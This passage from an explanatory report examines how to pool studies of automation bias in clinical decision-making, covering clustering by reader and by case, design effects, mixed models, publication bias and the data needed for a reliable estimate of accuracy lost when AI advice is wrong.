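Goddard and colleagues pooled four studies with 834 decisions, made by far fewer people. Hillson's row lists 63 and 57 decisions, or 120 in total, and the trial had 40 physicians, so each apparently made three. Tsai's 30 residents made 12 each.

Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. A physician who is poor at reading ECGs will probably get several of them wrong, so three decisions by one physician provide less information than one decision by each of three physicians. When different people work with and without the advice, as in Hillson's trial, the uncertainty grows by this factor:

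increase in variance = 1 + (decisions per reader − 1) × correlation between a reader's decisions

With three decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is 1.6 times as large as it would be if the decisions were independent. Hillson's interval would then widen from 1.02–1.51 to about 0.97–1.59 and would no longer exclude a relative risk of 1. In Tsai's trial, every resident read ECGs both with and without the computer's interpretation, so differences in skill between residents largely cancel out. Treating the decisions as independent may instead have made that trial's interval too wide.

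The same cases, like the same readers, contribute many readings. Southern and Arnsten used only one ECG, so testing another thousand residents would make the result for that ECG very precise but would not show whether a different ECG would mislead anyone. The imaging experiments with 12 or 15 cases where the AI was wrong have a milder form of this problem, and a meta-analysis that simply adds up their readings would make the pooled estimate look far more certain than it is.

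Statistical models can account for the same doctors and the same cases appearing repeatedly. Cusacovich and colleagues used one that gives each doctor a personal level of accuracy and each case its own difficulty. Their published interval for the odds ratio of giving the AI's wrong diagnosis, comparing doctors who saw it with those who didn't, is 0.89 to 5.19. Calculating the odds ratio from their counts without such a model gives 1.94, with a narrower interval of 0.87 to 4.34. Even the published interval may be too narrow, because such models usually assume that wrong advice affects every doctor and every case to the same degree.

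### Results that never reach the pool

Researchers may be less likely to publish an experiment in which wrong advice had no effect, and journals may be less likely to accept it. A pooled estimate would then be too high. The usual check is a funnel plot, which shows whether reported effects are larger in small studies than in large ones. Brini and Leung stress that this pattern can have several causes, including real differences between the people in small and large studies.

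In Goddard's pool, the study with the least weight had the highest relative risk, and the two with the most weight had the lowest. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but four studies are too few to test for it, and the highest relative risk is the one that combines readings with treatment recommendations.

Several of the 74 studies looked for automation bias and found none, but their results did not fit the meta-analysis. Results for early mammography software were mixed. Four studies found that inaccurate output lowered both sensitivity and specificity, while another four found that sensitivity rose and specificity fell. It was reasonable to leave these studies out of a pool of similar experiments with text advice, but the 26% is therefore not an average of all the known results.

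Goddard and colleagues also left out four studies because they had no control group. In these studies, answers changed from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, accuracy rose from 29% to 50% with the system even though 7% of answers changed from right to wrong. The rates of right-to-wrong changes are shares of all cases, like the 7% for tumour cells, so they would not have been comparable with the 26% anyway.

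Selective reporting within papers may bias the pooled estimates more than unpublished papers do, because many papers give only overall averages. If researchers report separate results for the cases the AI got wrong mainly when accuracy fell sharply, the published losses are too large on average. The published losses could also be too small, since a company testing its own product has little reason to draw attention to cases where the product misled clinicians.

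*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 10 of the 57 studies it reviewed described over-reliance or a related bias. The count doesn't measure how much accuracy clinicians lost in those 10, and the other 47 may have found no such bias or may not have tested for it. Rather than offering a single figure, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

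No peer-reviewed pooled estimate of the wrong-advice loss appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. To produce one, researchers would need four counts from each experiment, covering only the cases the AI got wrong: answers that were right both without and with the advice, wrong both times, changed from right to wrong, and changed from wrong to right. If different people worked with and without advice, the number of right and wrong answers in each group would be enough. Researchers would also need to know which reader and which case each answer came from. Few papers print all of this, but some researchers now release the underlying data. Cusacovich and colleagues have published the records of all 260 consultations, so anyone can check whether their doctors lost about 18 points when the assistant was wrong.
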